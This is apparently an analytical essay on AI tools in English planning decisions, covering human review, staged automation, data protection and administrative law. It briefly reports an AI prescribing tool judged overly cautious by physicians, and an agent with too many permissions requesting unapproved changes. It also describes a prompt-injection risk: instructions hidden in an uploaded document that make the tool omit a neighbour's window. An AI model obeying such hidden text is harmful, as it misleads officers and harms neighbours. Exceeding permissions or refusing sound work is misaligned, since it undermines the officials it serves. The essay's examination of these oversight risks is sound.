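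All the versions of this view concern the decision, but AI can affect an application before then. Maltby and Leow describe PlanAssist as a team of AI agents that work in the background and, among other jobs, validate what applicants submit. If a council sent an application back because an agent had wrongly marked it incomplete, the homeowner could lose weeks without any decision for an officer to review. Urbanist Architecture raises a similar worry that an agent with too many permissions could ask an applicant for changes no officer had approved.

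The promise also leaves out plans, because it covers only applications. Zoning a flood plain for housing does not involve an application, so the promise does not cover the flood-plain tool. The council would still vote on the plan, but the government has not promised that an officer will examine each site an AI recommends. By the time a developer applies to build there, the plan will have largely settled whether the land should have houses. Supporters could easily extend their rule to plans, and they probably should, because a mistake in a plan would do the most damage.

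### Somebody still has to decide what is routine

The promise is the same for every application it covers, whether trivial or serious. PlanAssist will start with householder applications, but MHCLG has said it is for "householder and other planning applications", so an officer might one day use it for both a garage conversion and 40 flats. "Review and approve" could take ten minutes for the garage and several days for the flats, and the promise does not specify how much review is enough.

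As supporters would point out, officers have always given harder cases more time and do not need a statute requiring it. But they used to find out which cases were hard by working through them. MHCLG says PlanAssist will triage applications, which means sorting them as they arrive. If the tool marks a case as straightforward, as it easily could with the extension that is really a separate flat, a busy officer will probably read it less closely.

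So even if a council has no official list of serious cases, its software may create an unofficial one by influencing which applications officers examine closely. I think this is a bigger problem than the lack of guidance, because the main attraction of the third view was that nobody had to classify anything. If the list were public, a neighbour could at least object to the category.

### Near-instant decisions

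MHCLG's long-term goal for routine cases is "near instant processing", which is hard to reconcile with an officer reviewing every line. Reading a 1,500-word draft report takes about six minutes, not counting the time needed to look at drawings, check citations or visit the site.

The goal could be modest. Neighbours will still need time to comment, so perhaps the tool would have everything ready when the comment period closed and the officer would decide within the day. The 58% figure is not alarming in itself, because if a five-hour assessment becomes a two-hour one, the officer still has plenty of time to check an extension. The danger comes if councils keep reducing the time after the administrative work has gone, because they can then do so only by cutting review.

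The government responds that the saved time will go back into judgement, and MHCLG says officers will have more time to visit sites, discuss proposals with residents and work on complex applications. But an officer cannot spend the same three hours on all of these, and the government mostly talks about complex applications because it wants 1.5 million new homes. Its promise does not set aside any of the time for checking the tool.

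### The first draft

An image with GadgetBond's article shows a householder application under a green stamp that reads "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review." It may be publicity and not a screen that officers see, but it illustrates the difficulty of judging an application independently once a recommendation has been made. An officer who starts with a recommended approval instead of a blank report is more likely to ask whether anything is wrong with the draft than whether the extension is acceptable. Experiments on people who review machine advice suggest that this can change what they notice.

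Omissions are especially hard to spot in a finished draft because the officer can only click through to policies that the tool found. Urbanist Architecture advises officers to look for omissions as closely as they check conclusions, by comparing the assessment with the original records and current drawings. It also warns that an applicant could hide instructions to the AI in an uploaded document. These could make the AI leave the neighbour's window out of its report, and an officer reading the same document might not notice them.

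The government has partial answers to this. MHCLG is working with experts, including the Planning Inspectorate, to make sure the tool handles policies, precedents and constraints correctly, and says the tool must comply with the law, including human rights protections. The audit trail should help an investigator see which documents the tool used. These measures should improve the draft, but officers may question a better draft less.

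Councils could reduce the effect by having the officer read the drawings and the neighbours' letters, visit the site if necessary, and write down a provisional view before seeing the tool's recommendation. This would use up some of the time the tool saves, but the council would have a record of how often the officer's independent view differed from the recommendation, which would be much better evidence of accuracy than a count of overrides. The 12-month phase with live applications would be a good time to try this, at least on a sample of cases.

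## The view that fewer decisions should be reserved

Supporters of this view would let software decide most routine applications and require a person only where a person improves the decision. England receives roughly 228,000 householder applications a year, so even one hour of checking on each would take about 228,000 hours that officers could spend on housing estates and flood risk.

### Comparing software with real officials

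In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), the American lawyers Coglianese and Lai argue that governments already run on algorithms, namely the human brain and the procedures by which legislatures, courts and agencies reach decisions together. They are responding to critics who say that AI in government is opaque, complicated and prone to bias, and they reply that these existing algorithms are arguably more complicated and easier to abuse. Their shorter essay, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), argues that officials should compare an AI system side by side with the imperfect process it would replace, and need not guarantee that the system is perfect.

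That process has two kinds of fault, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls bias and noise. Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) summarises the distinction. A biased official gives some factor too much weight, such as a similar case from last week. A noisy official is inconsistent, and might apply the same rule differently before and after lunch. In planning, noise means that two families in identical houses can propose the same extension and get different answers because different officers handled their applications. The law may allow both answers, but the family that was refused has good reason to object that the outcome depended on chance.

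Delay also causes harm that a count of wrong decisions leaves out. If a family needs a ground-floor bedroom for a daughter who uses a wheelchair, an eight-week wait harms her even when the council eventually approves the application.

A fair comparison requires an error rate for officers as well as for the tool, and councils probably don't have one for officers. Appeals reveal some wrong refusals but no wrong approvals. A council could learn more by giving the same 50 old files to several officers and seeing how often they disagreed.

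Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument" and find it far too optimistic for decisions about people. They are equally sceptical of the "Better Together Argument" that machines improve human decisions, which is the hope behind PlanAssist. They are right that inconsistency among a council's officers does not show that a particular tool is accurate.

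Coglianese and Lai want officials to proceed case by case, checking that the task suits machine learning and that the system would bring "demonstrable improvements over the status quo". In *Assessing Automated Administration* they also advise agencies to plan for public and legal controversy, which may be considerable. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe people's preference for human decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better.

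### Solar permits without a reviewer

American households that want rooftop solar panels usually need a permit from their city or county. The permit concerns the panels' safety, not their appearance. The US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed SolarAPP+ to issue these permits automatically. A contractor enters the design, and the software checks it against rules drawn from national model building, electrical and fire codes. If the design complies, the software approves it immediately. According to NREL's *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis*, the software also produces a checklist for the person who inspects the finished work.

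SolarAPP+ applies fixed rules and does not learn from data, so identical entries get identical results until somebody changes the rules. It accepts only residential rooftop systems, with or without batteries, that meet a list of eligibility conditions. Panels on an office or in a field go through the ordinary process.

Cook, Akar and colleagues (2024) compared SolarAPP+ permits with ordinary ones in *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)*. The table gives their results for solar panels without batteries.

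| Measure | SolarAPP+ | Ordinary permits |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a permit | 0 business days | 7 business days |
| Median time from application to passed inspection | 33 business days | 47.5 business days |
| Projects that failed at least one inspection | 35% | 29% |
| The same, leaving out Phoenix | 23% | 26% |

The figures on time support the fourth view well. A manual review takes a member of staff only 25 to 60 minutes, yet the typical applicant waited seven business days for it, and about 13% of ordinary permits took more than 30. Most of that time was spent in a queue. Removing the manual review removed the wait, and supporters hope for the same result with home extensions, although neighbours would still need their 21 days to comment.

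Delay also pushes up prices. Cook and colleagues cite studies finding that 11% to 33% of solar customers cancel their contracts, and that installers recover the cost from their other customers. Faster permits should prevent some cancellations.

The safest reading of the inspection results is that automatic permits made no clear difference. NREL found that SolarAPP+ projects failed 17% of inspections in 2021, against 27% for ordinary projects, in data from seven authorities, and that they failed about 29% less often in 2022. In 2023 they failed more often than ordinary projects, mostly because of Phoenix, which issued more SolarAPP+ permits than anywhere else. Cook and colleagues at NREL, which built the software, did not adjust for differences between the installers who use it and those who don't.

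Inspections may be a poor test of the software because they catch problems that arise during installation, after the software or a person has issued the permit. Among SolarAPP+ failures whose cause Cook and colleagues knew, 78% involved poor workmanship, which nobody could have found by reading the plans. About 17% involved an installation that did not match the approved plan, or a missing checklist.

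A home extension has no equivalent safeguard. An inspector could confirm that the builder had followed the approved drawings, but if the council should never have approved them, the extension would pass inspection and still block the light to the neighbour's kitchen.

California now requires local authorities to adopt automatic permitting for solar panels, which is close to the opposite of reserving the decision for a person. More than 70 authorities adopted SolarAPP+ in the last months of 2023, largely because of this requirement.

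### Loosening review in stages

SolarAPP+ can work without a reviewer because engineers agreed on its rules beforehand. A tool that uses AI to judge cases needs other evidence that it is safe. One way to gather it is staged release, in which people check every decision at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions, but no planning authority seems to have tried it yet.

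Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which legislators created in 2024, can temporarily waive rules so that a company can test AI under supervision. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians must independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, and that any treatment other than a cream or gel goes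 to its clinicians.

Two earlier Utah pilots let AI renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic covers nearly 200 common medicines, and Legion covers psychiatric ones such as antidepressants.

| | Nolla | Legion | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 requests | First 250 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 1,000 patients |
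| Later checks | 10% a month | Monthly random sample | 5–10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | 95% | Over 98%, then over 99% | One of several benchmarks |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes safeguards besides the stages. The AI must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and a patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time. Doctronic reports agreement rates and complaints every month. The state can end the pilot at will, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

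Doctronic's early results depend on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. That would miss both Nolla's target and Legion's. The figure rises to 97% if it includes cases in which a second physician sided with the AI. But second physicians reviewed only cases where the first had not approved the renewal, so their opinions could only raise the figure. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it overly cautious 31% of the time. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage.

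Doctors' groups objected to the design. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal. It has since set up a joint working group with the board.

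The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently, and that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a patient getting worse. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is a fair description of staged release, and its supporters would accept it, but they think continuous review is too burdensome once the evidence is good.

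### Stages for the extension tool

A planning version could look like this.

| Stage | Who decides | What officers check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An officer | Two officers assess every application separately before either sees the recommendation |
| 2 | The tool, unless a neighbour objects or the file is unusual | An officer checks every decision during a short waiting period |
| 3 | The tool, with the same exceptions | A random sample, and every case that draws a complaint |

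English councils could run the first stage now. The later stages would conflict with the national scheme of delegation, so Parliament or ministers would have to create a power to waive rules, similar to Utah's.

The waiting period in the second stage departs from Utah's approach. A patient can stop using a cream, but a council that revokes a planning permission normally has to pay compensation, and it cannot revoke one once the building work is finished. Officers would therefore need to check decisions before they took effect. This stage would save little time, but it would be meant to show how the tool performs when nobody has already done the same work.

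Nolla's 95% target would be too easy to meet in planning. If officers approve nine extensions in ten, a tool that approved everything would agree with them 90% of the time. A tool that wrongly approved half of the extensions officers would refuse, and made no other mistakes, would reach 95%. The council should measure agreement on approvals and refusals separately.

The number of cases would have to be larger too. When a tool makes no serious errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, a standard rule of thumb gives about 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 500 cases without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean serious errors in about 1,370 householder applications a year across England. Officers would need 3,000 such cases to bring that upper limit below 230 applications.

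Rare problems are harder to detect. If one application in 200 is really a separate flat, there is about a 60% chance that none will turn up in the first 100, so the council should add difficult past cases to the test.

Sampling in the third stage would not work if each council did it alone. The average English council receives about 60 householder applications a month, so a 10% sample is six. If the tool got 1% of cases wrong, the council would have a roughly even chance of finding no errors in a year's samples. Councils would have to pool their samples, and somebody would need the power to return every council to the second stage if errors increased.

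A council also could not copy Nolla's requirement of no serious adverse events, because harm from a planning decision can take years to emerge. A rash appears within weeks, but a homeowner in England normally has three years to start building after getting permission. Reviewers would have to judge the decision itself instead of waiting to see whether it caused harm.

### One error in every case

Consistency can make decisions worse if the tool is consistently wrong. Average squared error is bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose an extension design takes 20% of a neighbour's daylight, and council policy allows up to 22%. Officers' estimates average the correct 20% but typically vary by six points either way, while the tool always gives 24%.

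| | Bias | Noise | Average squared error | Extensions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 0 | 6 | 36 | About 37% |
| Tool | 4 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

The tool is more accurate than officers on average, but it refuses every one of these extensions, most of which officers would approve. Comparing only average accuracy could hide this difference.

Supporters reasonably reply that once somebody finds the fault, a programmer can correct it everywhere and the council can reopen the affected cases. Correcting officers' mistakes across 300 councils would take much longer. But the fault has to be found first, and the Phoenix figures show that an overall rate can hide what is happening in one place. Councils would therefore need to look at results by area, type of house and type of applicant.

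### Contested rules and absent neighbours

Engineers broadly agree on how to wire a solar panel safely. Even so, conflicts with local building, fire or zoning codes were among the most common reasons authorities gave for delaying SolarAPP+. Rules about house extensions are far more contested, because residents disagree about how much light a kitchen needs and whether a flat roof spoils a terrace. Whoever sets the thresholds for these rules decides those questions for the whole district.

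The thresholds would at least be easier to see than an officer's instincts. An elected council could consult on them, vote on them and publish them. The rule against fettering discretion would still require the council to let people argue for an exception, and allowing more exceptions would reduce the number of decisions it could automate.

Decisions that affect neighbours pose a harder problem for this view. A solar permit mostly concerns the household and the city. But a home extension also affects neighbours, whose only formal part in the decision is to comment, and defenders of a reserve of humanity would want a human to consider those comments.

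Sending every contested case to an officer would meet much of this objection. Patients in Utah have a similar right to ask for a physician, and this arrangement would extend such a right to neighbours. A neighbour could then delay an extension but not block it. However, a tenant who never saw the notice, or an elderly resident who finds the council's website confusing, would not object, and the tool would handle the application as uncontested. The tool should therefore also refer to an officer any case where it measures a substantial loss of light, even if nobody has complained.

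With these exceptions, the case for automating some approvals is fairly strong. Many extensions have little effect on anyone, and requiring an officer to sign them off adds little except delay. Possible refusals should still go to a person, as they apparently do in Canada's work-permit system, because an appeal takes months and an officer might find a small change to the drawings that makes the extension acceptable.

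### Too few flood plains to learn from

This view is hard to apply to the flood-plain tool, because staged release needs many similar cases. A council that renews its plan every five years would take 500 years to produce 100 plans. England's 317 councils together would produce about 60 a year, though many would have little land at risk of flooding. Even with more plans, evidence of success would come slowly, since a bad site may stay dry for decades. Nobody could show the "demonstrable improvements" that Coglianese and Lai require until long after people had moved in.

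The argument from delay is also weaker. An officer's hour is a large part of the cost of deciding on a porch, but very little of the cost of a housing estate. Noise matters less when there is only one decision, and a council can reduce it by asking several experts. There is also no agreed right answer for scoring the tool's choice of sites.

Parts of the work do suit software. Engineers can use past floods to test a model of where water will go, and if it outperforms existing methods, the council should use it. The council could do this without using the model to choose the sites.

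## When a recommendation becomes the decision

An officer who signs whatever the extension tool recommends decides the application in name only. This breaks the first view's rule that people make discretionary decisions and the third view's promise that a person will decide. The council has also automated its decisions without the staged checks that the fourth view requires.

The rules on high-risk uses deal with this by classifying tools in advance. Canada's rules cover even software that only advises, US rules apply when an output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and the EU's AI Act exempts tools used for preparatory work. The tests in data protection law and administrative law depend instead on how a decision was made, and courts have already ruled on the difference between advising and deciding.

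### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. If "solely" is read literally, a council could easily avoid the article by having somebody glance at each result before sending it out.

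The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) made the rules harder to avoid in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to the claimant, known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

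The CJEU applied three conditions. The first was that a decision had been made, and the court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The second was that the decision was solely automated, and the scoring met this condition. The third was that the decision significantly affected the person. For this, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

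This reasoning treats the decision as made when SCHUFA produced the score. No person had taken part in producing it, so the court did not have to ask how carefully the bank's staff had read the loan application. The court also wanted to close a gap that would have left OQ without an explanation. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

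Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful even if nobody complains, unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards. A planning authority would normally need such a law.

A council whose officers refuse nearly every extension the tool recommends refusing looks much like OQ's bank. But the court set no percentage for "strongly", and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The court also stressed that the case involved three parties. When a council runs its own tool, the applicant has to ask only the council for information, so the gap in legal protection is smaller, although the council may understand a model it bought no better than the bank understood the score.

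Regulators enforce article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low. The authority found that human review was inadequate and said a human should have reviewed those decisions first. Uber plans to appeal. The Uber case is easier than one in which an officer has the file open and agrees with the tool every time.

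### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced article 22 with articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

| | EU, article 22 | UK, articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
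| When a decision is "solely" automated | Not defined | When there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it |
| Use of health and other sensitive data | Needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus a contract or legal authority |
| What the person can do afterwards | At least obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | The same, and receive information about the decision |

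If an officer signs off an AI recommendation to refuse a homeowner's application without properly considering it, the refusal could be unlawful in the EU. In the UK, this would mostly change the council's duties. The council would have to tell the homeowner about the automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person review it, which is the weakest way of reserving a decision for humans.

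The rule on sensitive data is stricter. If a family writes that their daughter uses a wheelchair, the letter contains health data. A council could let the tool decide alone using that letter only if the council met one of the conditions in the table. It could avoid the restriction by withholding the letter from the tool, but the decision would then leave out the best reason for approving the extension.

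The Act does not define "meaningful", though it requires decision-makers to consider how far they rely on profiling. Ministers can make regulations, which Parliament must approve, saying what does or does not count. For now the most detailed account is draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says that the person involved should:

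- review the decision when they can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do this in every case, and the organisation should record how. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. A council at the third stage of a staged release, with officers sampling 10% of cases, would therefore be making solely automated decisions in the other 90%. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either. At least for data protection, this goes against the argument that officials can exercise their discretion in advance by choosing a tool's criteria.

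The older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, required the reviewer to know less. It treated a decision as not solely automated if someone "weighs up and interprets" the result before applying it. The ICO has a reason to be more specific, since its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

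The consultation on the new guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code does not seem to have been published yet, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) includes an article on what to expect from it. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September with the same powers, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

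### Companies, neighbours and houses

Data protection law covers only some planning decisions, because it protects living people whose personal data an organisation uses. A developer that applies through a company has no rights under these articles. The flood-plain tool uses little or no personal data, so the articles probably wouldn't cover its site list either, however closely the council followed it.

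A homeowner is in a better position. The ICO lists approving or refusing a permit among decisions with a legal effect, and planning permission is similar. But the ICO says a system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information, and the extension tool mostly evaluates a building. Drawings of a named person's house are probably personal data, so the homeowner has a reasonable argument. It is weaker than OQ's because SCHUFA was predicting how OQ would behave.

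In the ICO's view, a system that simply applies a rule written by a human is not making a decision of its own. If software checked a rear extension against the four-metre limit for a certificate of lawfulness, the homeowner might therefore have none of the safeguards, even if the software had measured from the wrong wall.

The neighbour's position is the least certain. A letter of objection contains personal data, and the tool may use it. The neighbour would still have to show that the permission had a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and losing some light in the kitchen might not be enough. If it were, they could ask for human intervention after an automated approval, which the English appeals system does not allow them to do. A neighbour who never wrote in would have more difficulty, because the council might not have used any data about them.

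### Whether an English council can delegate to software

Administrative law protects people regardless of whose data the council used. In England, the starting point is section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972, which lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, a sub-committee, one of its officers or another local authority, but does not list software.

Courts have read the list strictly. In the Hillingdon case of 1986, a London council had let the chair of its planning committee authorise enforcement action alone. The court held this unlawful because a single councillor is neither an officer nor a committee. By the same reasoning, a council almost certainly can't delegate such a decision to a program.

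When Parliament has wanted computers to make decisions, it has said so in legislation. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows certain benefit decisions to be made "by a computer" if an official is responsible for its operation. Planning law has no equivalent, and the national scheme of delegation also requires an officer or a committee to make the decision. Local government law would therefore not let the extension tool refuse an application, even though data protection law would, subject to safeguards.

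None of this stops an officer from using software for help. It is harder to say when an officer who takes advice has stopped deciding, a question that arose in English planning law long before AI. In 1970 the High Court quashed a planning minister's refusal to let a company, Lavender, dig gravel on farmland. The minister had explained in a letter that the policy was to refuse such applications if the agriculture minister objected. The judge ruled that the planning minister had, in effect, left the decision to a colleague. The planning minister could have given the colleague's opinion great weight, but only while remaining willing to disagree with it.

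A council that told officers to follow the extension tool unless a neighbour objected would be in much the same position as that minister. If overloaded officers adopted every recommendation without being told to, a court would need other evidence of what had happened.

### Pintarich and the mental process

The Australian case of Pintarich concerned a letter that looked like a decision. In 2014 a tax official entered some details into a template system, which produced a letter to the taxpayer. The letter gave a payout figure of about A$839,000, described as including interest. Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office later said it had never agreed to waive the remaining interest.

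The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office in 2018, by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter met the second requirement, but the official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" had to develop as governments automated more of their work. Kerr also thought it wrong for an agency to disown what looked to everyone else like its decision.

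The majority's test can leave people worse off, even though it seems to protect human judgement. In the SCHUFA case, the court called an automated output a decision so that OQ would have rights against it. Under Pintarich, an output with no human thought behind it may not be a decision. A homeowner could start building, relying on an automated approval, and then learn that the council had never approved the work.

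European administrations have had similar disputes. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, describes a case in Amsterdam in which a digital form denied an applicant COVID support. The authority argued that the form's response was not a formal decision, which would have left the applicant with nothing to appeal. The District Court of Amsterdam rejected this argument.

Pintarich doesn't bind English courts, and English planning practice suggests the opposite rule. In 2021, staff testing software for Swale Borough Council in Kent accidentally issued joke decisions on five real applications. The council said its legal advice was that the notices were binding until overturned. That rule is safer for a homeowner who has relied on an approval, but it also lets an approval nobody considered take effect and leaves neighbours to challenge it.

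Since the Robodebt inquiry reported in 2023, the Australian government has consulted on a general legal framework for automated decisions, but there seems to be no new law that reverses Pintarich. Some Australian statutes, including social security law, avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the responsible official's own decision.

A narrower privacy reform starts on 10 December 2026, according to leymish/labs' *Privacy Act, 10 December 2026* (2026). Organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act will have to say in their privacy policies when they use programs for decisions that significantly affect people. *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), from the Australian regulator OAIC, says this includes programs that "make or inform" such decisions. The duty therefore covers advisory tools, but it requires only disclosure, and the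 Act generally does not apply to the local councils that handle most planning applications.

### Signs that the extension tool has decided

The courts looked at how people behaved as well as at who signed. A council can do the same with four kinds of evidence.

An officer who forms a view before reading the AI recommendation is more clearly the one deciding, but UK data protection law does not require this order. The ICO asks only that a person get involved before the decision takes effect and while they can still change it, so an officer who reads the recommendation first can meet that requirement.

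**Time per case.** An officer who decides 40 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 11 minutes for each. If reading the draft report takes six minutes, the officer has five left for the drawings, letters and policies. Short times are better evidence than long ones because they can show that an officer could not have considered the file. An officer who spends an hour on a case may spend most of it correcting the draft's formatting.

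In the SCHUFA case, the crucial fact was how often banks followed a low score. A low override rate proves little by itself, since officers should rarely need to correct a good tool. The rate can also differ between recommended approvals and recommended refusals. If the extension tool handled 1,000 applications and officers changed 20 of its recommendations, all from refusal to approval, the overall override rate would be 2%, but the rate for recommended approvals would be zero.

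| Tool's recommendation | Applications | Changed by officers | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Refuse | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Officers are clearly exercising judgement over refusals. To find out whether they do the same for approvals, the council could give officers a random sample of those 900 files without the recommendation. If they refused 3% of the sample, the council would expect about 27 refusals among the 900. There were none, so the tool's recommendation would seem to be replacing the officers' judgement whenever it favours the applicant.

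Conticelli discusses a hypothetical case in which a local authority consults an AI program about a licence to sell newspapers and maps at a kiosk. The program only gives an opinion, and the authority has discretion over the decision. But the authority refuses the licence based solely on the AI's recommendation, words the refusal in general terms, and won't disclose how the program works. Legal experts from several countries considered the case. According to the Austrian report, the applicant must be able to understand which factors led to the refusal, though this might not require disclosing the source code. Italian law would require the authority to explain the process clearly, if necessary in notes written afterwards.

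Written reasons are weaker evidence that an officer has considered a case now that tools such as PlanAssist draft them in full. A fluent paragraph about daylight may be the officer's considered view or text that the officer never questioned. Stronger evidence comes from how often officers rewrite the draft and whether they can explain a decision without consulting it.

Officers can also lose control because of how an organisation designs its systems. Terry Carney, in a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), describes welfare software in Ontario that displaced caseworkers as legal decision-makers. The caseworkers developed complicated workarounds to recover some discretion. Carney also compares tools that sort unemployed people by their risk of staying out of work. Australian caseworkers had little scope to change the result, while those in Germany and Switzerland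 kept the final say. A council would be moving towards the Australian arrangement if officers could accept the extension tool's recommendation with one click but needed a manager's approval to change it.

In the example of 1,000 applications, the tool's recommendation has probably become the decision for approvals but not for refusals. Homeowners would have little reason to complain. A neighbour could ask a court to quash an approval because no officer had really decided it, but would normally have only six weeks to do so, and the council would hold the figures on timing and overrides. If the council published those figures every few months, separately for approvals and refusals, the neighbour would have some evidence for a challenge.

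## Whether human review catches mistakes

A planning officer can read every file, make a genuine decision on each one and still miss the tool's errors. All four views rely on human review somewhere, and the third relies on it for every application. Assessing any of them therefore requires knowing how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

### Green's argument

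In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals, including the GDPR and Canada's directive. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasize human discretion over the final decision, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that these policies share two flaws.

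The first flaw in these policies is that people are bad at reviewing software's recommendations. They defer to the software when it is wrong, and their decisions to override it are often mistaken. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have tended to err in the other direction, often overriding recommendations to release defendants. They have also often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

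The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that an agency can adopt a poor tool on the grounds that a person will catch its errors, and then blame that person when they don't. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If the extension tool overlooked a kitchen window, a council could blame the officer who had 11 minutes for the case, rather than the managers who set the workload or chose the tool.

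Green also thinks reviewing software's recommendations is inherently hard. Governments buy software because it does a task better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. That can be harder than doing the task themselves, especially if the software produces only a score. But Green was writing before governments began using language models, which can cite the page that supports an answer. Newer experiments have measured how much difference that makes.

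### Caseworkers with a chatbot

There seems to be no published experiment in which planning officers review AI recommendations. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food benefits. Their job is fairly similar to a planning officer's because both apply complicated rules to individual circumstances, although the caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide cases.

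Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions whose answers expert auditors had checked. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from 53% to 100%.

On average, caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly alone and 70% with the chatbot's suggestions. These averages don't show how caseworkers did when the chatbot was wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers on 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

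| | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| No suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% |
| Correct suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% |

On the easy questions, more than half of the people who would have known the answer seem to have abandoned it after a wrong suggestion. That figure is uncertain because only four questions were easy, but across all 35 questions, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

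The caseworkers also ignored good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of hard questions right. They reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time, whatever its quality. Their opinion of its accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (0.04). Years of experience made little difference.

Because Gosciak and colleagues set the chatbot's accuracy, their findings don't go out of date as models improve. The bigger doubt is whether they apply to planning, because the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas a planning officer can check the drawings. About 37% of participants also failed an attention check. The results were similar for those who passed, and the researchers think that including the others better reflects a busy office.

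### Recommendations that quote the file

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for a California court whose staff review debt claims when the defendant has not responded. The work resembles checking a planning application because staff compare each file, about 55 pages long, with a list of legal requirements. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on, so staff can check the recommendation.

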